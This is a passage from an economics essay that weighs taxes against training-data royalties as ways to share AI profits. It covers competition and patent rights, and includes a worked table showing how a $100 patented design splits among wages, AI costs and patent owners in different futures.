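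Unlike a royalty on AI developers' revenue, a tax can capture some of NVIDIA's profits. Raising the tax rate on NVIDIA's operating income by two percentage points would bring in about $6.2 billion a year if all that income were taxable. A government could give that money to creators or to everyone. But a levy on revenue would collect money from OpenAI even while it makes losses, which a profit tax wouldn't. Countries that buy AI from abroad may also find it easier to charge for local sales than to tax a foreign chip company's profits.

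The sceptic's case is weaker for extreme rulings. The largest possible award for the books in the Anthropic settlement was $72.4 billion, more than the company's annual revenue at its current rate. Competition may also be less intense than the price cuts suggest. According to MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don’t Tell Us*, most demand for a new model doesn't come from users of rival developers' models. Demirer and colleagues also found that most firms mainly use a single model.

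Competition also depends partly on ownership. Open-weight models are cheap partly because their makers let anyone run them. Followers can catch up faster where courts won't enforce a leader's ban on distillation. Even NVIDIA's margin may depend partly on its patents, trade secrets and software. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that innovators captured only about 3 percent of the social returns from major technological advances in the second half of the twentieth century. Those innovators worked under patents that expired and copyright that didn't cover ideas, and they might have kept more with broader rights, so the estimate supports the sceptic less than it seems to.

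### If AI does most of the work

The best reply to the sceptic is that rights over outputs and inventions become more valuable as AI replaces paid work. Suppose a patented design sells for $100. Today $60 of that pays the people who work on it and $10 pays for AI, which leaves the patent owner $30. The table compares this with two futures in which AI does all the work.

| Where the $100 goes | People do most of the work | AI does it cheaply | AI does it, but computing is scarce |
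|---|---|---|---|
| Wages | $60 | 0 | 0 |
| Payment for AI | $10 | $5 | $90 |
| Patent owner's profit | $30 | $95 | $10 |
| 5% royalty for training data, out of the payment for AI | $0.50 | $0.25 | $4.50 |

When AI is cheap, a patent owner keeps $95, including the $60 that used to be wages. Without a patent, rivals push the price down to $5, and the $95 goes to buyers instead. Cheap AI also shrinks the royalty for training data, because developers earn less per design. If developers' contracts gave them the patents, developers would collect the $95 in every industry where customers used their models to invent.

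A patent owner can keep the price high only if the patent is broad. If a rival can ask a model for a different design that works just as well, competition will bring the price down even though each design has its own patent. Copyright gives its owner even less power over the price because it doesn't stop others from creating the same thing independently.

The reply also depends on AI becoming cheap. If computing stays scarce, as in the last column, its owners take most of the $100, as Restrepo's model predicts for income in general, and the patent is worth only $10. Royalties then matter much more, at $4.50 per design instead of $0.25. Korinek and McKelvey's estimates point towards cheap AI, while NVIDIA's profits point towards scarce computing. Both can be true, because routine designs may need only an old, cheap model while the hardest inventions need the newest one and a lot of computing.
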